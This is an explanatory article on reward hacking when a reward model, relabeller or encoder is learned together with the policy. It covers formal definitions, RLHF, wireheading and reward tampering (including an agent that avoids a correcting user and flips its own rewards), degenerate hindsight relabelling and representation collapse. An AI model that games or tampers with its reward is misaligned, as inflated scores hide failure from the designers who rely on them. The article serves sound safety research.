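# Reward hacking when the reward is learned alongside the policy

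## How a reward can be learned while the policy is trained on it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get larger rewards. In the textbook case, a person writes the rule that produces the reward, or the environment supplies it (such as a game's score), and the rule stays fixed while the agent learns. Some designers instead train the rule on human judgements or other data, and some keep training it while the agent learns from it. The agent's reward can then rise because the rule changed, even if the agent does the task no better.

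The basic terms need only a small example. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for rewards of 1, 2 and 3. That list of numbers is the *reward function*; in general it assigns a number to each action in each state of the environment. The *policy* is the part of the agent that chooses actions, and the part that training improves. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, so a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 4. Usually later rewards count for less: a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If the robot cleans one room per step and γ is 0.9, the attic followed by the kitchen returns 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the opposite order returns 3.9. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, what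 training tries to raise is the expected return, called the value of the policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

### Why designers learn a reward

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but they cannot score every moment of the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice that such agents need. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict people's judgements and used its predictions to score the agent.

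A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better. The network, a *learned reward* $\hat r$, gives each moment of a clip a number, and the model of the person's choice between clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)+\exp\sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}$$

Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities match the choices people made. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way, although no one had written a reward for them. It needed 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

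Developers of chatbots adopted the same idea under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the policy is a language model and the learned reward scores its answers. Training maximises that score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The learned reward stands in for the *true objective*, which is what the designers want done, and problems arise where the two differ.

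### What it means to hack a reward

Call the stand-in a proxy. Take a true reward $R_1$, a proxy $R_2$ and some set of policies. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If the proxy reward and the real reward rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, a change that improves the proxy score can make the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

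Suppose the robot's owner values all three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can act randomly, this second proxy becomes hackable too. A robot that cleans the attic six times in ten and does nothing else scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the owner's reward. A robot that cleans the attic five times in ten and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the owner's reward.

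Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant (it gives every policy the same value) or both rank every policy identically. Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both. The result holds because a policy's value is a weighted sum, the reward for each action in each state times how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each non-constant reward is a direction in that space. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in visit counts raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Where randomising policies fill the space around a point, some policy produces that change.

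The result is weaker for finite sets of policies, where there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the original statement by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Neural networks trained by small adjustments to action probabilities are closer to the continuous setting, where the stronger result applies.

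The theorem establishes that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition arguably too strict. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a looser one. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some ordinary base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In their traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes under normal driving. When the automated cars were trained on speed alone, they blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting.

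Under the strict definition, a learned reward that has decayed to a constant counts as unhackable, because it ranks all policies equally and so can't rank a worse policy above a better one. But if the constant is high, the agent gets a high training score even when it has made no progress on the task. *Reward hacking* therefore has to be defined slightly more broadly, as a rise in the reward used for training that comes with a fall, or no gain, in the true objective.

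Two related terms are narrower than reward hacking. *Wireheading* means taking direct control of the reward signal by altering the program that computes it or the program's output. Rats did something similar in a 1954 experiment, repeatedly pressing a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines *reward tampering* as any inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, including the sensor data it reads and the human feedback that trains it. This definition excludes gaming a badly written reward. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) earlier described hacking as a generalisation of wireheading.

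### Frozen rewards and moving ones

The simplest arrangement is to train the reward, freeze it, and then train the policy. The policy cannot alter a frozen reward, but it can shift to behaviour on which nobody has checked the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accuracy on one distribution of answers does not guarantee accuracy on the shifted distribution that an optimised policy produces.

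When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in an endless volley. The learned reward had captured only part of the true one. They addressed this with *joint optimisation*, which updates the policy and its learned reward during the same run. The policy plays, people compare fresh clips of its play, the reward model is trained on the new comparisons, and the policy continues training on the revised reward. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model for 200 passes before the policy began to learn, so that the agent would not settle irreversibly into bad habits learned from an untrained reward model.

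So updating the reward is often a cure for hacking, and *Cooper* (2025), a method for language models, reports the same benefit from adjusting the reward model during training. The price is that a rising score becomes harder to read. Write $J(\pi,\phi)$ for the value of policy π under a learned reward with parameters φ. When both change, to π′ and φ′, the score changes by

$$\underbrace{J(\pi',\phi)-J(\pi,\phi)}_{\text{new policy, old reward}}\;+\;\underbrace{J(\pi',\phi')-J(\pi',\phi)}_{\text{same policy, new reward}}$$

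With a frozen reward, the second bracket is zero. The first may still contain hacking, but at least it is measured by a fixed reward. With a moving reward, the whole gain can be in the second bracket. If the robot cleans only the attic, and the learned reward for the attic rises from 1 to 3, its score triples while the house looks the same as before. Comparisons between clips of equal length also leave the level of the reward undetermined, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned reward to a mean of zero for this reason, and they judged their agents on the games' true scores where these existed.

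### Three routes from the policy to its reward

The most direct way to learn a reward while training the policy on it is to write a single objective and raise it by changing both together. Such an objective is *self-referential* because its value depends on a reward that the same maximisation also sets. *ETHER* (Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) presents an objective of this kind for agents that learn from failed attempts by giving those attempts new goals after the fact (hindsight relabelling). It notes that the objective has degenerate solutions, including a learned reward that counts every attempt as a success.

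The policy can also influence the learned reward through the training data. In the backflip experiment, people judged clips of the agent's own behaviour, so the policy determined what they were asked about. This degree of influence is useful, as the Pong failure shows, but it becomes dangerous when the agent's actions can also sway people's answers or determine which of several rewards is learned. Researchers call such a learning process riggable.

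The same model can also produce the answers and supply the reward. A language model can grade its own answers, or training can reward whichever answer appears most often among the model's samples (a majority-vote reward). The reward then changes without separate reward training, because every update to the model also changes how its answers are graded. Wang and colleagues note that a reward taken from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots. When the judge shares weights with the model it grades, there is little reason to expect it to catch errors that the model misses.

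### What the reward's own training is for

A policy's influence on its reward can cause damage, but how much depends on the objective used to train the reward. The three possible objectives have very different effects, which are easiest to see by comparing how each handles an uninformative reward, one that gives the same number to everything.

If the learned reward is trained only to raise the policy's score, the score can reach its maximum without any change in the policy. Suppose the reward can output anything from 0 to 1. Each training step raises the output on whatever the policy is doing, and the best possible result is an output of 1 everywhere.

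A constant reward does badly when the reward is trained to fit evidence. Under the loss that Christiano and colleagues used, it gives each clip in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so its loss is ln 2, about 0.69, for each clear preference. A reward that has learned anything from the answers can have a lower loss. The policy's score does not appear in this loss, so training does not push the reward to rate the policy highly, although the policy can still exploit the reward's errors. This protection depends on the quality of the evidence. It is strongest when the evidence is an *independent signal* that neither the policy nor its training can change, such as a checked answer or a fixed set of demonstrations.

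The reward can also be trained to lower the policy's score, as a way to look for whatever is wrong with the policy's current behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with one component of the reward. A second network learns to tell the policy's situations and actions from those of the trusted base policy, and training subtracts a penalty that grows exponentially with that network's output. A policy that gets a high proxy score through strange behaviour is also easy to tell from the base policy, so the penalty rises.

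In the traffic simulator, the base policy's median true reward was −2.28 thousand (higher is better). The policy trained on the proxy without the penalty fell to −57.38 thousand, while the one trained with the penalty reached −1.15 thousand. That last figure is for the best of several penalty strengths, and picking the best requires knowing the true reward, which a designer in the field would not. The method also depends on the base policy's behaviour as a fixed point of comparison. Without such a reference, training a reward only to lower scores could lower them all equally, which would make the reward uninformative.

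### Blind steps and deliberate influence

None of these failures requires the agent to understand its own training. When a reward is trained to raise the policy's score, a gradient step on it (a small adjustment of a network's parameters in the direction that improves the objective) makes the reward more generous. Enough of these steps can produce a judge that passes everything, even if no part of the system represents the reward or predicts how it will change.

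To manipulate its reward deliberately, an agent must also choose actions now because of how they will change its reward function later. Everitt and colleagues work through a grid world in which the designers want diamonds brought to a goal area, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Passing a user corrects the mistake, and two special tiles let the agent flip the reward for rocks or diamonds itself. A standard optimal agent, which maximises the reward it will actually receive, sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that evaluates the future by its present reward function, but foresees that changing this function would change its later actions, avoids the user and the tiles and gathers rocks. An agent that evaluates the future in the same way but lacks that foresight neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it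 ends up gathering diamonds as intended. These are deductions about optimal agents rather than results from training runs, but they show that the danger depends on whether the agent's planning takes into account future changes to its own reward function.

In the loop that Christiano and colleagues built, each policy update treats the current learned reward as fixed, so it does not credit an action for changing what the reward model learns next. This protection depends on the learning algorithm, and changing the algorithm can remove it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their results by changing their own inputs, such as a recommender that changes who its users are. When they added meta-learning, an outer training process that tunes the inner one, strong meta-learners in their toy recommender improved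 their performance this way. Q-learning, a standard method that Everitt and colleagues thought might naturally ignore future changes to its reward, also failed some of the tests for such incentives.

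## Objectives that let the agent choose its own reward

Giving failed attempts new goals began as a remedy for rewards that come too rarely. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) use a row of bits to illustrate the problem. The agent flips one bit per step and receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With more than 40 bits there are over a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts out acting at random will practically never see any reward but −1 and has nothing to learn from.

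Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) treats a failed episode as a success at reaching the state where it ended. If the agent was aiming for 1111 and ended at 1011, the episode is still a good example of how to reach 1011.

1. Draw a goal and a starting state, and let the policy act. The policy takes the goal as an input along with the current state, so one network can learn to pursue every goal.
2. Store each step in a memory (the replay buffer), together with the goal and the reward that the goal implies.
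3. Pick one or more substitute goals. In the simplest version this is the state in which the episode ended.
4. Store the same steps again with the substitute goal in place of the original, and recompute the rewards to match.
5. Train the policy on random batches from the memory, then start another episode.

The substitution is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. It requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. In the bit-flipping task, a standard algorithm handled up to 13 bits without HER and 50 with it.

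### Two functions that HER takes for granted

Steps 3 and 4 require someone to supply two functions. The *relabelling function* $m$ takes a state and returns a goal that the state satisfies. The *predicate function* $f$ takes a state and a goal and returns 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Andrychowicz and colleagues explicitly assume that both functions are available and that $f(s, m(s)) = 1$, which means that each state must satisfy the goal $m$ returns for it.

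In their robot-arm experiments, both functions were easy to write, and training could not alter them. A goal was a target position for a box or puck, $m$ read the object's current position from the simulator, and $f$ checked whether the object lay within a small tolerance of the target.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes HER as still the usual relabelling method when the reward is a yes-or-no signal given at the end. It also points out that HER's assumptions fail for goals such as "wash up the dishes". Many different states satisfy that goal, and a single state can satisfy several goals, so no simple formula maps a state to the one goal it achieves.

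Denamganaï and colleagues work on a small case of this kind. Their agent sees images of a simulated grid world and gets instructions such as "pick up the blue ball". Relabeling a failure would require an $m$ that maps an image to an instruction and an $f$ that checks whether an image and an instruction match. An earlier method, HIGhER, learned $m$ from episodes the environment had confirmed as successes, so it had no training data until the agent had succeeded a few times by luck. It also still needed a ready-made $f$. Denamganaï and colleagues wanted to learn both functions alongside the policy.

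### The joint objective

They write the problem as one maximisation over all three components:

$$J_{HRL}(\pi,m,f)=J_{RL}(\pi)+J_{HER}(\pi,m,f)$$

The first term is the ordinary expected return, computed from the environment's reward on the goals that the environment set. The second is the return on relabelled failures:

$$J_{HER}(\pi,m,f)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi(\cdot|g),\;f(\tau,g)=0}\;\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{t_i}\gamma^{t} f\big(s_{t+1},m(s_{t_i})\big)\Big]$$

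The computation starts with a goal $g$ and an attempt $\tau$ that failed to reach $g$. For a chosen moment $t_i$ in the attempt, $m$ supplies a new goal based on the state at that moment. Each step up to $t_i$ then earns a reward of 1 if $f$ accepts the new goal there and 0 otherwise, and the result is the usual discounted sum of these rewards.

Neither $m$ nor $f$ occurs in $J_{RL}$, so changing them while the policy stays fixed leaves this first term unchanged. The environment's reward can affect $m$ and $f$ only indirectly, by influencing which attempts the policy makes. No part of the objective compares the output of $f$ with the environment's reward.

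Such a comparison is possible because the environment reports after every episode whether the agent reached the goal it was given, so the correct output of $f$ is known for that goal and final state. Denamganaï and colleagues considered requiring the learned reward to agree with the environment's but left the requirement out. They reasoned that the policy only needs some feedback to begin learning, though they grant that the omission may affect the final policy. If the learned reward had to agree on the commanded goals, a single failed episode would rule out a predicate that accepts everything. Early in training, however, this requirement would not be enough on its own, because a predicate that rejects everything fits the data perfectly if the agent has never succeeded.

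### A predicate that accepts everything

The simplest way to exploit the second term is to set $f(s,g)=1$ for every state and every goal. In the grid world an episode lasts at most 40 steps, and the discount factor is 0.98. An attempt that uses all 40 steps then earns

$$\sum_{t=0}^{39}0.98^{t}=\frac{1-0.98^{40}}{0.02}\approx 27.7$$

whatever the agent did in it. Compare an accurate predicate. If the agent picks up the wrong object on the last step, and $m$ correctly names that object, the relabelled attempt earns $0.98^{39}$, or about 0.45. The always-yes predicate pays some sixty times more, and it pays the same for every behaviour of that length. No action earns more than another, so the second term gives the policy no gradient.

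That conclusion depends on episodes being equally long, and in this task they aren't, because an episode ends as soon as the agent picks up any object. Under the always-yes predicate, an agent that picks up the wrong object on step 5 earns about 4.8, while one that wanders until time runs out earns 27.7. So there is a gradient, and it pushes the policy to delay picking anything up, which is worse than no signal because the task is to pick up objects.

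The equation also has a problem. It sums only over failed attempts, those with $f(\tau,g)=0$, where $f$ is the learned predicate applied to the attempt's final state. If $f$ accepts everything, no attempt counts as a failure and there is nothing to relabel. $J_{HER}$ is then an average over an empty set, which is undefined, or zero if read as a sum. Denamganaï and colleagues describe the always-yes predicate as maximising $J_{HER}$, but this holds only if the environment decides which attempts failed.

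Their pseudocode for the full agent uses the learned predicate for this test too. If the predicate always returned yes, the agent would never relabel an episode. It would also record each episode's final state and commanded goal as a confirmed success, and the algorithm trains the relabelling function on those pairs. The harm would come from false training data rather than from an inflated score.

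### A relabeller that returns one goal

In the other degenerate family, the predicate still works but $m$ fails. In an example from Denamganaï and colleagues, $m$ returns "pick up the grey box" for every state, and $f$ is the environment's own predicate, which accepts that goal only when the agent is holding the grey box. The policy would then be trained on only one instruction and learn none of the others. Their definition also covers functions that return only a few distinct goals.

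It is less clear whether training would get there, because this relabeller usually scores badly when the predicate is accurate. Suppose each failed attempt ends on step 10 with the agent holding the wrong object, and that in a fifth of them the object is the grey box. Truthful labels earn $0.98^{9}$, about 0.83, on every attempt, while the constant label earns the same on a fifth of them and nothing on the rest, averaging 0.17. Training $m$ to raise this score with the policy fixed would therefore move $m$ away from the constant label.

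The two kinds of label tie only when the policy fetches the grey box whatever it was told to do, so that every failed attempt ends with the box in hand and the constant label is true. The second term then gives no reason to change the policy or the relabeller, except to reach the box faster. But the first term still counts against the policy, since it fails every instruction that names another object. With an accurate predicate, the constant relabeller is therefore a possible stable point for the second term, but it does not offer a shortcut to a high score.

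It becomes a shortcut when the predicate also fails. Let $m$ always return "pick up the grey box", and let $f$ accept that goal in every state and reject all other goals. Every attempt at any other instruction then counts as a failure, even if it succeeded. Each gets the grey-box label and earns 1 at every step, so a 40-step attempt again collects 27.7. This pair still works as a shortcut when the equation is read literally, unlike the always-yes predicate.

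The pair can also arise from a design that looks reasonable. Denamganaï and colleagues extend HIGhER by deriving a predicate from the relabeller, so that $f$ doesn't have to be supplied separately. A state satisfies the new goal if $m$ returns the same goal for it as for the last state. But if $m$ has collapsed to a constant, the predicate accepts that constant goal in every state. In HIGhER the relabeller learns from confirmed successes, which works against such a collapse. A relabeller trained on $J_{HER}$ would have no comparable protection.

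### True labels that teach little

Even a perfectly accurate predicate doesn't guarantee useful labels once states can satisfy several goals. Matthews and colleagues built a benchmark with up to 512 goals from Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools. The goals range from "stand next to a tree" to crafting a diamond pickaxe. A relabeller that learned to maximise $J_{HER}$ in such a world would pick the true description that held longest, because the objective gives reward at every step on which the goal holds. A goal that was true from the first step takes no skill to reach, yet it gives as much reward as the always-yes predicate.

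Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, identified a close relative of this problem in settings where the task rewards are given and only the labels are free. If one labels each attempt with the task on which it scored highest, most attempts end up under the easiest task. Their correction subtracts from each score a quantity $\log Z(\psi)$, which is roughly what a good policy could earn on task $\psi$. The probability of giving attempt $\tau$ the label $\psi$ becomes

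$$q(\psi\mid\tau)\propto p(\psi)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t,a_t)-\log Z(\psi)\Big)$$

where $p(\psi)$ is how common the task is to begin with. Say one attempt earns 10 on task A and 1 on task B, and another earns 8 on A and 4 on B. By raw score, both belong to A. Estimated from these two attempts alone, $\log Z$ is about 9.4 for A and 3.4 for B. After subtraction the first attempt scores 0.6 on A and −2.4 on B, while the second scores −1.4 on A and 0.6 on B, so each task gets one attempt. Eysenbach and colleagues show that HER is the special case in which the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal, which leaves the state actually reached as the only possible label.

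This normalisation handles tasks of unequal difficulty, but it relies on reward functions that distinguish between behaviours. If a learned $f$ accepts every trajectory for every task, all tasks give the same reward and have the same $\log Z$, and the formula reduces to $q(\psi\mid\tau)=p(\psi)$. The labels are then drawn at random, regardless of what the agent did.

### Has anyone observed this?

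Denamganaï and colleagues say that they do not plan to optimise $J_{HRL}$ directly, and their agent, ETHER, learns $m$ and $f$ from a separate communication game, in which one network describes images and another matches the descriptions to them. The always-yes predicate and the constant relabeller are properties of the formulation that can be verified with algebra, but they were not observed in a training run. It is not known how readily gradient training would find them, though the grey-box arithmetic suggests that this differs between the two families.

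Experimental evidence suggests that uninformative labels are useless to the policy, whatever produced them. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train robot policies that follow spoken-style instructions. A separate vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) identifies what the robot accomplished in videos of failed attempts, then judges whether each attempt in the group accomplished it. Training the policy does not change this model's weights, and the original task reward determines which groups of attempts need relabelling.

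In a simulated task, "close the microwave", the policy's success rate rose from 0% to 94%. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts but left the attempts, rewards and variety of instructions unchanged, success fell to 0%. In another control, they assigned rewards at random, and the policy did little better than without relabelling. So the benefit came from the match between label and behaviour, which a constant relabeller destroys almost entirely.

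Xu and colleagues also let the judge abstain in two ways, and found that removing either one reduced the gains. The judge can answer that nothing interesting happened, in which case the attempt is dropped, or that it is unsure, in which case the attempt earns half a point. On a physical robot, 160 attempts raised the success rate from 0% to 56%, compared with 22% without relabelling. The judge is fixed but can still label attempts poorly, which the researchers list as a limitation.

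### Distances that can shrink to zero

The same weakness appears in a reward that has neither instructions nor predicates. A natural way to reward progress towards a goal is to measure how far away it is. For the bit-flipping task, Andrychowicz and colleagues mention the reward $-\lVert s-g\rVert^2$, which simply counts the wrong bits. The agent cannot change how bits are counted. With camera images, though, pixel-by-pixel differences say little about distance in the world, so designers often train an *encoder* $\varphi$, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The reward becomes

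$$r_\varphi(s,g)=-\lVert\varphi(s)-\varphi(g)\rVert$$

This reward can never exceed zero. If training adjusts $\varphi$ to raise it, a constant encoder reaches that maximum whatever the agent does, because this encoder gives every state the same embedding as the goal.

Few designers would train an encoder on that reward alone. A common alternative is to train it on prediction. The agent learns to predict the next embedding from the current one, and a planner then picks the actions whose predicted outcome lies closest to the goal, as *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) describes. The prediction loss is

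$$\lVert P(\varphi(x_t))-\varphi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

with $P$ the predictor. Unfortunately a constant encoder minimises this as well, since a constant is easy to predict. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) calls preventing this collapse a central design concern for such models.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the embedding loss with standard value learning, which trains each state's estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Both methods use their own output as a target, but the value target also includes an actual reward from the environment at every step. The embedding loss and $J_{HER}$ include no such reward.

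### What stopping the gradient does

Researchers nevertheless train encoders on this loss, usually without collapse. The standard method is a *stopped gradient*, which treats the target $\varphi(x_{t+1})$ as fixed when computing an update, even though the encoder produced it. The encoder then learns to make its current embedding a better basis for prediction, because the gradient leaves out any reduction in loss that would come from making the target easier to predict.

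An example with two states shows the difference. The environment alternates between $x$ and $y$. The encoder gives $x$ the number $a$ and $y$ the number $b$, and the predictor multiplies the current number by $p$ to guess the next. The total error is

$$(pa-b)^2+(pb-a)^2$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the best $p$ is 0.8 and the error is 0.45. Halving $a$ and $b$ cuts the error to a quarter of that, about 0.11, with nothing learned about the states. Ordinary gradient descent shrinks the values in this way, since each small step reduces $a^2+b^2$ as long as any error remains.

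If we now stop the gradient through the targets ($b$ in the first bracket and $a$ in the second), a small step lowers $a$ by 0.48 times the step size and raises $b$ by 0.96 times the step size. The effect on $a^2+b^2$ is proportional to $1\times(-0.48)+0.5\times 0.96$, which is zero, so the encoder can redistribute the numbers but can't shrink them. This works because $p$ was the best-fitting linear predictor, and the errors of such a predictor are uncorrelated with its inputs. The update is therefore at right angles to the current embedding.

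Tang and colleagues prove more generally that the covariance matrix of the embedding's coordinates stays constant throughout training if the predictor is always optimal, the gradient through the target is stopped, and the steps are very small. The coordinates therefore keep their lengths and the angles between them.

The guarantee applies to coordinates, not to states. In the two-state example, $a$ falls and $b$ rises until they are equal, so the embedding no longer distinguishes $x$ from $y$, even though it has not shrunk. With two or more coordinates that start out pointing in different directions, this can't happen to all of them, because they would all be constant across states and therefore parallel, which the fixed angles rule out.

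Tang and colleagues checked both conditions on 100 randomly generated environments, starting with two coordinates at right angles. With an optimal predictor and a stopped gradient, the coordinates stayed close to perpendicular. When the researchers let the gradient flow through the target, or added noise to the predictor, the coordinates began to line up. Under further assumptions, including transitions that are equally likely in both directions, the updates never reduce a measure of how much the embedding captures about the environment's dynamics, but they can stop improving the embedding before they reach the best one.

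The theory covers simple cases. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves that stopped gradients avoid collapse in linear models, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the soundness result as holding for linear encoders and a fixed policy. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) finds that stopped gradients also protect against collapse in a simplified model of classification. These proofs don't cover large networks, whose designers use stopped gradients because they work in practice, often computing the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The agent in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) still trains towards a target with a stopped gradient, combined with a loss designed to keep the coordinates from duplicating one another.

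Stopping a gradient changes only the path that training takes, and a constant encoder remains a perfect solution to the loss. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* objects to the current remedies for this reason, since the encoder still learns from the prediction loss, the source of the collapse. It proposes training the encoder to pick out the true future state from a set of candidates instead. A constant encoder gives every candidate the same probability, so its loss is worse than that of an encoder that can tell them apart.

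Stopping the gradient through the goal's embedding does not automatically prevent collapse under the distance reward. Suppose the same two states serve in turn as each other's goal, and the encoder is trained to raise $-(a-b)^2$. With the full gradient, $a$ and $b$ both move towards each other at every step. With the gradient stopped through the goal's embedding, only the current state's embedding moves, so the two still meet, but at half the speed, because there is no predictor to absorb the difference between them. Preventing the collapse requires stopping the gradient on both sides, so that the reward trains only the policy and a separate objective trains the encoder. The corresponding change to $J_{HRL}$ is to hold $m$ and $f$ fixed while the policy learns from the second term, and to train them on a different objective.

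An encoder that avoids collapse can still give a bad reward. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* reports that in a cup-handling task, three standard remedies, including a slowly updated target, all prevented collapse but failed to separate tipped cups from upright ones. A planner that relies on distances between these encodings can accept a tipped cup as upright.

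## When partial collapse does as much harm as total collapse

Denamganaï and colleagues define a relabeller as degenerate whether it always returns the same goal or returns only a handful. They say partial collapse "is just as harmful", and give the example of a relabeller that emits only three of the task's instructions, which would pass a test for constant output "while remaining useless". They offer no experiment or calculation to support this.

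The harm from partial collapse depends on what the collapse removes. When it leaves some goals out of training, the damage grows with the number of missing goals, so keeping three labels is better than keeping one. But if it lets failures score as well as successes, a single kind of failure can ruin the policy and do more damage than a reward that carries no information.

### Two tolerances that disagree

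Denamganaï and colleagues give two ways of setting how much collapse is too much. Both start from a fixed set $X$ of states and the goal that $m$ returns for each. The counting tolerance $c$ is a whole number, and the relabeller counts as collapsed if it returns at most $c$ different goals. The diversity tolerance $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the relabeller counts as collapsed if two states drawn at random from $X$ get different goals with probability at most $\delta$:

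$$|\{m(s):s\in X\}|\le c \qquad\qquad \Pr[m(s_1)\neq m(s_2)]\le\delta$$

They call the two tests equivalent, but the tests agree only for a constant relabeller. If label $i$ covers a fraction $p_i$ of the states, the diversity is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. Three labels used equally often have a diversity of 0.67. Eighteen labels, with one on 95% of states and the rest sharing the other 5%, have a diversity of about 0.10. Only the three-label relabeller has collapsed under the label-count test with $c=3$, and only the eighteen-label one has collapsed under the diversity test with $\delta=0.5$.

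The number of labels is the better guide to how many goals the policy is taught. Diversity has a precise meaning when the predicate is derived from the relabeller, as in the extension of HIGhER, where a state satisfies the new goal if $m$ gives it the same label as the last state. Two random states get the same label with probability one minus the diversity, which is 33% for the three equal labels and 90% for the eighteen lopsided ones. The constant relabeller earned 27.7 on a 40-step attempt under such a predicate. If the states in an attempt were like random draws from $X$, the relabeller with eighteen labels would earn about 25 and the one with three would earn about 9. By this measure, the relabeller with more labels is much closer to total collapse.

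Meeting either tolerance does not show that the labels are correct. When Xu and colleagues shuffled instructions between groups of attempts, the variety of instructions stayed the same, but the robot learned nothing.

Low diversity can also be harmless, as the best relabeller in the experiments of Denamganaï and colleagues suggests. This hand-written oracle named the object the agent had picked up and gave an empty instruction whenever the agent held nothing. After a million observations, the agent trained with it succeeded 74.4% of the time. Another oracle described the surroundings whenever the agent held nothing ("wall in front, blue box on the right"), and its agent reached only 61.7%, little better than the 58.0% of an agent with no relabelling. On test images, the better oracle's labels included a visible colour just 6% of the time. Presumably the other 94% of images got the empty label,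 which would put its diversity at about 0.12, close to that of the lopsided eighteen. The standard errors on the two success rates are 6.8 and 3.9 points, so the gap between the oracles is not firmly established. But an agent could clearly perform well with almost constant labels, as long as the few informative ones were accurate.

### Goals that are never taught

Counting instructions is the easiest way to see the harm from missing goals. Denamganaï and colleagues describe their task as having one instruction for every combination of colour and object. The environment's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Pickup Dist*, lists six colours and three types of object, which makes 18 combinations. The standard level also has instructions that name only a colour or only a type, for a total of 27, but Denamganaï and colleagues used an altered version, so this example uses 18.

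Suppose the agent always succeeds on an instruction it has been taught and succeeds 20% of the time on any other, as it would by picking up one of five objects at random. If the relabeller teaches three instructions, average success is

$$\frac{3\times 100\%+15\times 20\%}{18}\approx 33\%$$

The agent reaches 20% with no instructions taught and 24% with one, and each extra instruction adds 4.4 points. Teaching three instructions therefore brings three times the benefit of teaching one, though both leave the agent far from the 100% it would reach with all eighteen. If there were 1,800 instructions, teaching three would give 20.1% and teaching one would give 20.0%, so the harm would be practically equal.

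The example assumes that the policy learns each instruction separately, so it may underestimate how much going from one label to three helps. If every relabelled attempt carries the instruction "pick up the grey box", the policy can fit all of them while ignoring the instruction. With three different instructions, it can't ignore them. If the three are "red ball", "blue key" and "green box", they also cover half the colours and every type of object, so a network that learned each word on its own could follow "pick up the red key" without ever having seen that instruction.

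Collapse to a single label may also do more harm than this suggests. An agent that has learned to fetch the grey box regardless of the instruction succeeds on one instruction in eighteen, or 5.6%, which is worse than picking at random. Relabelling would then have made the agent perform worse than it would have without relabelling.

### Narrow labels in practice

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) measures this sort of loss in simulated robots. Each robot has two or three objectives, such as moving fast and saving energy, and gets a list of weights that sets how much each one counts. A single policy has to serve every possible weighting. Relabelling replaces the weights the robot was given with weights that match the trade-off it actually achieved. A hopping robot that falls over after a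 few dozen steps has still achieved some mixture of speed and energy use, so training treats the failed run as what the designers asked for.

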